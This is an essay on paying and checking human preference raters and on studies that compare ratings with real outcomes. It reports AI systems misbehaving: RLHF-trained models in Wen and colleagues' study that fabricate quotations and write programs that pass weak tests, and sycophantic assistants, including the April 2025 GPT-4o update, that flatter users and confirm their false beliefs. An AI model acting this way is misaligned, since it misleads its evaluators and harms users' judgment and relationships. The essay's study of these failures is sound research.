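In schemes based on other people's answers, honesty is guaranteed to be a good strategy only if the others are honest and careful too. Suppose the other raters all save time by choosing the warmer answer, which appears first half the time. Two of them agree on every comparison they share, and their answers to different comparisons match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, while two careful raters scored only 0.18.

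A careful rater who joins them does even worse. If the warmer answer is also the better one in 75% of comparisons, and this rater finds the better answer 80% of the time whether or not it is the warmer one, the rater agrees with the others on 65% of comparisons and scores 0.15. Choosing the warmer answer every time, as the others do, would raise the score to 0.50 and save the time spent looking up eviction law. If raters learn from their pay, more of them will adopt this shortcut. The labels will then become less useful but more consistent, so a developer who measured quality by how often raters agreed would see an improvement.

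The Bayesian truth serum partly protects against this, since a minority view can earn more than the majority's. If raters predict that 10% will choose the cautious answer and 20% do, that answer scores log(20/10) = 0.69. But if only 5% choose it, it scores log(5/10) = −0.69, while the warm answer scores slightly above zero. A housing lawyer who foresees this, because she knows how few raters have heard of the rule on unpaid rent, earns more by choosing the warm answer even though it is wrong.

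The proof that honesty pays assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, which economists call a shared prior. This excludes the lawyer's situation, because the lawyer knows that others lack the relevant information and so doesn't treat a personal opinion as a sign that they agree. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. The assumption is especially doubtful when a company mixes paid experts with general raters.

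When the truth serum works as intended, it rewards raters for saying what they believe. It will therefore pay raters who believe that the brisk letter is good advice for saying so, whether or not they are right.

### Letting the ratings decide the reward

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, gave employers a stake in their ratings of invented candidates. They asked 72 employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 CVs each, and told them that the candidates did not exist. The task took a median of about 30 minutes. Each employer's only reward was the CVs of ten real students, whom the researchers selected to fit the preferences that the ratings revealed. Employers therefore had little reason to take part unless they wanted good matches, and careless ratings would have produced poor ones.

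Employers rated their interest in each candidate from 1 to 10, and separately rated how likely the candidate was to accept a job, so they didn't have to mark down a strong candidate who might go elsewhere. A grade average one full point higher, such as 4.0 instead of 3.0, raised interest by about 2.2 points. A prestigious internship raised it by 0.9 points, the same as an extra 0.41 of a grade point. An extra internship the summer before also helped, but an ordinary summer job, such as waiting tables, made no clear difference.

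These results are plausible, but they don't show that the reward improved the ratings, because every employer received it. Kessler and colleagues also acknowledge that employers may not read invented CVs as carefully as real ones, and that the ratings don't lead directly to hiring. The reward also encourages truthful answers only about preferences that affect the matches. The researchers ignored preferences about race and gender when they chose the real candidates, so an employer who hid such a preference got the same matches as one who revealed it.

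Linking ratings to a reward is not enough if the questions don't suit the raters. Repeating the study at the University of Pittsburgh produced much weaker results. An extra grade point raised interest by less than 0.3 points, and a third of the CVs got the lowest possible rating, more than twice the share at Pennsylvania. Many of the employers wanted graduates in particular subjects, which the invented candidates often hadn't studied. One civil engineering firm complained that its matches included no civil engineers. In a second round, the researchers asked employers which subjects they would consider. An extra grade point raised interest in candidates from those subjects by 0.94 points, and had no reliable effect for the rest.

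The Pennsylvania employers had a stake in their ratings, influenced which students they saw, and could use the result. They didn't know how the people they rated would perform, since they hadn't worked with any of them. A developer could do something similar by asking an assistant's users to compare answers to invented questions, then adjusting each user's assistant to the preferences that user showed. Users who wanted a good assistant would have a reason to answer sincerely, though someone who enjoys flattery would get more of it. Contract raters who don't use the assistant would gain nothing from the adjustment.

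### Paying for preference labels

The schemes differ in what they require as well as in what they reward. Companies already use versions of the last two in this table to check hired raters:

| Scheme | What it rewards | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, or one binding choice | An honest statement of what the rater wants | Raters who will use the answer |
| Scoring rule | Truth about an event | News of what happened |
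| Output agreement and peer prediction | Agreement with others | Several raters for the same comparison |
| Bayesian truth serum | Sincere opinion, if raters share a prior | An answer and a prediction from each rater |
| Repeated comparisons | Consistency, as a sign of care | Some comparisons that each rater sees twice |
| Planted questions | Care on easy comparisons | Comparisons with clear answers |

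A company can rarely pay raters for correct preference labels, because the correct answer is seldom known. Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that it also can't judge a rater by how well the finished assistant performs, since training mixes that rater's labels with many others. It can instead pay for consistency. Under their simplest proportional scheme, a rater's pay depends on the share of repeated comparisons on which the rater makes the same choice both times.

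How much the company learns about a rater's attention from each check is given by

information = c² / (1 − c²η²),

where η is the share of comparisons the rater attends to and c is how strongly the check depends on attention. Take the earlier rater who flips a coin on every fifth comparison, so that η is 0.8. When careful people choose A 70% of the time, c for an expert check is only 0.16. If careful raters reverse their own choice 1% of the time, c for a repeated comparison is 0.98. One repeat then tells the company as much as about 96 expert checks. If careful raters reverse themselves 10% of the time, it is still worth about 42.

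In theory, the company needs many checks only because raters dislike uncertain pay. If a rater cared only about average earnings, a single check would be enough, since luck would even out. Liu and colleagues compare payment schemes using proofs and simulations, so we don't yet know how real raters would respond. When pay depends on consistency, a rater who quickly picks the same warm, wrong answer twice earns more than a careful rater who sometimes has second thoughts.

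In the golden-questions experiment, Liu and colleagues paid 90 real people, recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research volunteers and paid workers, to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were planted as a check. Workers knew there was a check and that it would look much like the other questions, and they earned a bonus worth half their basic payment if they got both planted questions right.

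For half the workers, the two planted questions were ordinary comparisons with a very clear answer. Workers who got both right chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to pick a particular response, and the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking questions seemed better at identifying careful workers, but the gaps differ by only about four percentage points, or less than a third of one comparison per worker. With 45 people in each half, this difference could be due to chance.

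Liu and colleagues suggest that the planted questions may also encourage care, but the experiment can't show this because everyone could earn the bonus. The instructed version in particular tests little more than whether workers read the instruction. Although the task was to choose the safer response, the researchers chose the required one at random, and in one case workers had to pick tips for humiliating a former partner over a response that mostly warned against it.

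The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the results are weak evidence about cases like the tenant's, where the danger is hard to see. A company could plant harder questions if experts had established the answers. A bonus would then reward truth to the extent that the experts were right, and it would give raters a reason to look up the law. It would help less with mistakes that extra effort doesn't reveal, and persuasive wrong answers have misled evaluators even when they were paid for accuracy.

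### An illustration: raters who use the answers they choose

A developer could combine several of these ideas by making raters bear the consequences of some of their choices. In an invented example, a company recruits people who have practical questions of their own, such as how to speed up a laptop or feed a family cheaply for a week. Each person submits ten questions, compares two answers to each, and promises to follow the preferred answer to one question, which the company draws at random after all the choices are in. Anyone who breaks the promise loses a deposit.

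Suppose following the better answer rather than the worse one saves the rater $40 in time and money, and six extra minutes of thought again raise the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points. With ten questions, the extra care is worth 0.20 × $40 × 1/10 = 80 cents, less than the $1.50 that the time is worth. With four questions it is worth $2, so the rater should spend the extra time. The company has to choose between more labels and more careful ones, unless it adds a bonus.

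This gives raters a stake, because a bad choice may hurt them, and has them rate answers for their own use, because they asked the question and may have to act on the answer. It gives them influence over their own week, but influence over the assistant only if the company trains on the labels and raters believe that it does. It doesn't tell them how the advice will turn out. A tenant who took part might still carefully pick the brisk letter and find out about the eviction rules a month later. To fix that, the company would have to ask raters again after they had followed the advice.

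The scheme also works only for questions where a bad answer does little harm. No company should hold a tenant to a promise to stop paying rent, so the labels would come mostly from questions about things like laptops and shopping lists. Hiring raters to follow the answers to other people's questions wouldn't solve this. They would have a stake in the answers, but a contractor with working heating can't test advice meant for someone whose heating is broken.

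## Studies that measured both the rating and the result

Raters who have to act on an answer may choose more carefully, but this improves their labels only if they can recognise the better answer before trying it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can do this. On Planorama, a website they built, people compared two AI-written plans for answering a question and then answered it with the help of one of them.

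### Choosing a plan, then using it

Half of the 300 questions were mathematics problems and half were trivia questions that took several steps to answer. For example, a user has to find out who the first tsar was before looking up where he was born. Four language models, including GPT-4o, supplied two plans for each question. Each plan listed what the user should work out or look up at each step, but didn't give the answer.

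The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. For each question, they saw two plans and said which one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or declared a tie. The website then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their preference. It showed the steps one at a time, next to a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia, and allowed three minutes. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan, or about 19 votes on each pair and seven attempts with each plan.

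Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they would already know the answer. A plan might therefore look good simply because better problem-solvers had used it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person at the same time. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

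P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly skill affects the result. Suppose γ is 1. Users with a skill of 2 will succeed 73% of the time with a plan whose difficulty is 1, while users with a skill of 0 will succeed 50% of the time with a plan whose difficulty is 0. The raw success rates favour the harder plan, although the skilled users would have succeeded 88% of the time with the easier one.

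The difficulty estimate also took into account how long users needed when they answered correctly. Balepur and colleagues counted the plan with the lower difficulty as the more helpful one, then checked how often different predictions picked it:

| Prediction | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority vote | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
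| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Which plan worked better for GPT-4o itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Most users preferred the less helpful plan in 129 of the 300 pairs. Based on the percentages in the table, most preferred the more helpful plan in about 152 pairs, and users split evenly on the other 19. A reward model that predicted these votes perfectly would make the same 129 mistakes.

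Each subject had only 150 questions, so chance could move any of these percentages by about eight points in either direction. The users' scores are therefore consistent with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 60%, and GPT-4o's lead over them in mathematics could be luck.

Seven attempts per plan are also weak evidence of which plan is better. Suppose the attempts identify the better plan in three pairs out of four. Someone who always chose the better plan would then appear to be right only 75% of the time, and someone who chose it 60% of the time would appear to be right 55% of the time. Users' judgment may therefore have been better than the table suggests.

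Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Because the website assigned plans at random, some users got the plan they had voted for and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. If people knew what would help them, those who got their choice should have done better. The result also makes it unlikely that users were each choosing well for themselves and only looked wrong as a group.

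### What drew the votes

Users favoured shorter plans and plans with fewer steps. In trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they favoured plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because it looked orderly. Together with a readability score, these features explained 12% of the variation in votes in mathematics and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in mathematics and only 5% in trivia, where shorter plans did work better. The AI judges relied on surface features even more than users did, and in trivia they preferred plans with more steps.

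Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which users voted for the less helpful plan. One pair was for a question about the notable works of the film-maker Andrew Stanton. Users preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". Five people who used the preferred plan typed its phrase into the search tool and reached an irrelevant page. Two thirds of those who used this plan answered correctly, compared with all of those who used the other plan.

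In another case, users had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each. The popular plan was to add up her points over all 15 games before dividing. The other plan was to divide first, which gives 23 points per game, then subtract the 14 from free throws and two-pointers to leave nine points, or three three-pointers. Everyone who used this second plan was right, compared with 30% of those who used the popular one. Few people used each plan, so these percentages mean little on their own, but they illustrate the kind of difference between plans that voters overlooked.

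Some faults were impossible to see in advance. One popular plan relied on a single search that brought up the wrong page, while its rival split the task into two searches that worked. This is close to what Xing calls "hard because hidden", and an expert might not have done much better. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and GPT-4o with the least helpful plans, and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. A paid expert checking those plans would have found no errors in many of them.

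People could spot obvious faults. The researchers included comparisons in which one plan was clearly incorrect, along with other attention checks, and excluded only seven people for failing them.

### What the users lacked

Planorama's users were closer to the tenant's position than a hired rater is, because they had to answer the questions themselves, even though they hadn't come up with them. They also had a reason to answer well, since the twelve best performers each won an extra $50. But they gained nothing by voting well, because the vote didn't affect which plan they got, and they voted before they could know how either plan would turn out.

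The study can't isolate the effect of any one of the four conditions, because every user was in the same position. It does suggest that own use isn't enough, since people who were about to do the task still chose little better than chance. Any of the other three conditions might have improved their votes. The failed search suggests that outcome knowledge would have helped, because users couldn't have detected the failure by taking more care. The basketball plan is less clear, because a user with more reason to think about the vote might have noticed that the arithmetic used larger numbers than necessary.

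A new version of the experiment could separate these explanations. The website could give some users the plan they voted for, which would add influence and a stake but no knowledge. It could show other users, before they voted, how earlier users had done with each plan. If people voted no better when they had to use the plan they chose, there would be little point in making raters bear the consequences of their choices.

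The questions also had a single correct answer and took three minutes at most. Plans for following a diet or handling a landlord may be easier to judge in advance in some ways, because people have experience of their own habits, and harder in others, because more can go wrong.

### Vocabulary and code

An earlier experiment from the same research group found a similar gap in learning. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a flashcard app for people studying difficult English words for a graduate admissions exam. A language model wrote two memory aids for each word. For "benevolent", the model might write that the word sounds like "benefit", and that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

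Students who got a word wrong saw one of the two memory aids and rated it from 1 to 5. Those who got the word right saw both and chose the one they thought would help them more. The app also counted how many attempts they needed to learn each word. Over three months, 45 students provided 2,684 judgments and learning results.

The ratings and the choices favoured the same memory aid in 67.5% of the pairs where the researchers could compare them. Ratings agreed with the learning results in only 50.7% of pairs, and choices in 40.7%. The 40.7% figure comes from just 59 pairs, and guessing would often produce a result that low, so it doesn't show that students preferred the worse memory aid. Individual students' ratings also had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how quickly they learned the word.

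The app measured learning within a single session, so an aid that made little difference that day might still have helped in the exam. The researchers also didn't want to rely on learning speed alone, because a memory aid can work well and still be bizarre or offensive. Similarly, a tenant might object to a letter that got the heating repaired by threatening the landlord's family. The researchers combined all three measures to train their model.

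Programmers can test an assistant's suggestions almost at once, which ought to make their judgments more reliable. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone. The others had an AI model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

Programmers working without a model took about 400 seconds per task. Those with the smaller of two CodeLlama models took 10 seconds longer, and those with the larger one took 64 seconds less. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated it less helpful afterwards. Their comments suggest this was because the larger model's suggestions often didn't fit the code around them and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five.

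This evidence is thin because each version of the assistant had only 25 to 35 users, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. All the models are several generations old. The programmers' judgments were still somewhat informative. GPT-3.5 saved the most time, 78 seconds per task, and programmers accepted more suggestions from it than from either CodeLlama model.

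The researchers found it more informative to check whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Programmers kept code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama model, which matches the differences in speed. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and programmers often do it just to have a closer look. After a minute, they have had a chance to find out whether the code is any good.

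The programmers rated the assistants after finishing, so they knew how their tasks had gone, but not how long the same tasks would have taken with a different assistant. Someone who finishes in 336 seconds will notice the time spent waiting for slow replies, but can't notice the 64 seconds saved. Seeing the outcome helps a rater less when there is nothing to compare it with.

### Evaluators paid to be right

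In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people more for correct judgments, which none of the studies above did. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. The model argued for one of two possible answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Ten students with programming experience checked computer programs under a similar scheme, with ten minutes for each program.

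The evaluators judged work from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Training raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly increased the share of correct answers. They also approved more of the wrong ones:

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | A reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
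| Passages | A reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the set-up in the top row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, more than the 50% expected from guessing at random, even though they earned twice as much for being right.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain this result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Even if a bonus motivates evaluators to use all three minutes, they don't have time to check an invented quotation against the whole text. The trained models produced more convincing fabrications of this kind, and their faulty programs passed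 the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

Because every evaluator could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it. They might have been even worse.

Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The software also gave the model in training passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

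Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena set-up with a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. When they gave the newer model the shortened passages, it learned very little, but it did not repeat the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

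They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or the set-up behind the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that set-up's reward model had the same fault. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool paid evaluators who have too little time, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model produce such answers. Their experiment may show, by accident, what happens when neither the model nor whatever scores it has the facts. A rater who judges advice about rent without seeing the lease or knowing the law is in a similar position to a reward model that has never seen the passage.

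### Raters who contradict themselves

A rating can't predict a result very well if the same person would give a different rating tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels don't record a settled preference. Political scientists noticed in the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart often gave nearly random answers, apparently because they had no opinion and didn't like to admit it. Other people form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

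The paper gives examples from two public datasets. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Inconsistent raters also seem to push the overall verdict toward "harmless". In a dataset where 100 people scored prompts for harm, the less consistent half gave scores that averaged 13 points lower out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. For instance, if two consistent raters call a prompt harmful and three inconsistent ones call it harmless, removing those three changes the verdict to "harmful".

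But a flipped verdict isn't necessarily correct. Nobody measured whether the prompts led to harm, and a person can be consistently wrong. Part of the link between consistency and high scores may also be arithmetic, because someone who gives almost everything a 95 has little room to vary.

The samples are small too. The test of differently worded prompts used seven pairs, only three of which had the same meaning. About 71% of the ratings on those three pairs differed by 15 points or less. The researchers classified 57% of 44 repeated ratings as reflecting no real opinion, but they chose those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% applies to inconsistent ratings and not to labels in general.

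These raters also gave scores, whereas a preference label records a comparison, which doesn't change if a rater's scores for both answers rise or fall by the same amount. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Random changes of mind are also unlikely to explain much of the Planorama result, because they largely cancel out over 19 votes per pair.

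### Advice and well-being

The effects of personal advice can take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Most discussed relationships, careers and everyday habits every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged their views, depending on their group. Another group had no chatbot.

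After the sessions, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did. They also felt better and were more ready to act on the advice. But over the three weeks, they reported being slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that real people seemed less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that made users feel almost as well understood as people did.

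In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Stanford (2026) describes related research in which users preferred agreeable AI even though it left them more convinced that they were right and less empathetic.

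A difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction with other people is itself a rating, but the trial suggests a problem that waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings may not solve. The users' ratings may have accurately described how the conversations felt. The harm was to their friendships, and someone who finds a friend a little disappointing is unlikely to blame a chatbot. If the researchers had asked users to rate the chatbot again a month later, it might still have scored well.

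Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model so that its replies were either warm and personal or cool and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions as more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to four. A developer who compared the versions only on the first day would have overestimated the warm versions' later lead almost threefold.

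After a month, warmth had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. Participants had also rated how helpful each conversation was, and the warm versions had no advantage at any stage. People assigned to talk about emotional matters found their conversations less helpful on average than those assigned to talk about politics, and finished with slightly worse emotional health. Helpfulness ratings therefore matched the results, while ratings of how likeable or engaging the model was did not.

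This is encouraging, though two findings of no difference are weak evidence that the rating predicts the result. Asking about helpfulness isn't enough on its own. Planorama asked people which plan would help them, and they chose little better than chance. They hadn't used the plans they were judging, unlike the people in the trial, who rated conversations they had just had.

Another British trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings after people had time to act on the advice. In the trial, 2,302 people each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the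 control group's.

At the follow-up, the researchers also asked people whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. These hindsight ratings were the same in both groups, as was well-being. Ratings and well-being were also both slightly higher when GPT-4o had personal information about the user.

People who followed advice about a problem rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't follow it, and their well-being had improved more. The control group, who received suggestions about their hobbies, showed the same pattern. Without that group, a developer might well have wrongly concluded from these figures that the advice worked. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who act on suggestions were already more ready to change.

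Some conversations with AI seem to have lasting benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging from a system built for that purpose. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, their distress scores had fallen by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 points in the control group, so nearly three quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A user who rated the chatbot at that point would know how much better they felt, but not how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot.

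## What feedback from users of deployed assistants shows

Trials that follow people for weeks are expensive, but companies that run AI assistants already collect feedback from huge numbers of users who will act on the answers themselves. If bearing the consequences were enough to produce good labels, this feedback should favour answers that serve users well.

Some user feedback is approval, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, which the user can give without risking anything. Other feedback records what users do, such as whether a programmer keeps the code an assistant wrote. The programmer has a stake in that choice, because they will have to repair any bad code they keep. Users usually give both kinds of feedback before they know how the assistant's work will turn out.

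### Approval before and after acting

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's groundless suspicion that the neighbours are spying, call a user's partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The researchers measured the potential for distortion because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user really valued or what happened later.

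To find out how common such conversations are, they analysed about 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a stronger model graded the potential for distortion in the rest from none to severe. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

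The approval data came from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, dated October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were positive. The approval rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the pattern was similar across topics.

Approval fell well below average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted Claude's moral judgments or acted on its words. Some users had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives, then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". But approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

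Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers defined the categories, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that people rate better once they know the outcome and can recognise it. Their instructions for identifying distorted actions required the user to express regret and link it to Claude's influence. A user who sent the message and was pleased with the result didn't count, so low approval in this group is unsurprising. In the false-belief group, the signs of adoption included thanking Claude and saying that it had opened the user's eyes, and grateful users are likely to click thumbs-up.

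The higher approval for conversations with mere potential also calls for some caution, because users choose whether to rate. Anthropic expects them to rate mostly when a conversation is notably good or bad. Suppose 1,000 people get flattering advice and 1,000 get frank advice, and 600 in each group are satisfied. With flattering advice, 10% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 2% of the others click thumbs-down. That gives 60 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 88% approval. With frank advice, the shares are 5% and 4%, which gives 30 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, or 65% approval. The approval rates differ by 23 percentage points even though the two groups are equally satisfied.

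Trust could produce the same result. Someone who tells Claude they trust only its ethical guidance fits the description of severe potential and probably also likes Claude.

Timing has a smaller effect. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with this potential became more common over the same period. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, their approval would be about one percentage point above the overall average even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month.

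### People rating flattering advice

Users who approve of a flattering reply don't see the franker one they might have received. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving some people flattering replies and others critical ones.

To measure how much ordinary assistants flatter users, one study first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

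In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In two others, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the flattering replies changed their answers by these amounts:

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
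|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People who used the flattering chatbot to discuss a conflict of their own were also about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. All three effects in the table were smaller when the conflict was real, but people still preferred the flattery. The effects may have been smaller for reasons other than the conflict being real, because the conversations also differed in length and subject.

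Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

In the second experiment, all participants read the same reply, but some were told it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the reply higher when told a person wrote it, but it didn't influence them any more. A rating can therefore change while the effect of the advice stays the same.

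Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. They seem to have wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received one, so asking them to reward honesty might not have changed their ratings.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what happened to participants' relationships. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't follow up to see who apologised. They also asked people to recall fairly ambiguous conflicts, in which some participants may well have been in the right. They didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Still, the replies that raised approval also made people less willing to make amends, and these people were judging advice about their own lives.

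### Training on approval

This preference for flattery affects an assistant only if training passes it on. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the reward model strongly favoured the kind of answers users seem to prefer, the share of distorting answers among those selected should have risen. The share hardly changed, so the reward model did little to encourage or correct such answers.

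One example shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is worse. A tired user with a report due at five hadn't eaten by one o'clock and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user. The reward model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, raters would choose the first answer 73% of the time.

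The researchers counted the first answer as disempowering, but many people would be glad to get it. They acknowledge that users' approval may partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some of the conflict between users' approval and the researchers' measure may therefore be due to how they measured disempowerment.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

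OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Adding a reward can have this effect even if it counts for less than half of the total. Suppose the main reward takes off 0.3 points for flattery and users' clicks add 0.5. If the clicks make up 20% of the total, flattery changes an answer's score by

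0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14,

and the model learns to avoid it. At 40%, the change is

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02,

and the model learns to flatter.

Before the release, OpenAI had given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, although none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were not using the model to solve problems of their own, yet they gave a better warning than the users who were, probably because they had spent a lot of time with earlier models and could compare it with them.

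User feedback still had some use. It was among the signals OpenAI was watching in the two days after the release, when the company realised that something was wrong.

It is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Experiments that train models on simulated user approval can separate these causes better.

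In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when users come to regret what they did. It would do less for Claude users who went on believing in a conspiracy, or for anyone else who never notices the harm.

### Training on what programmers do

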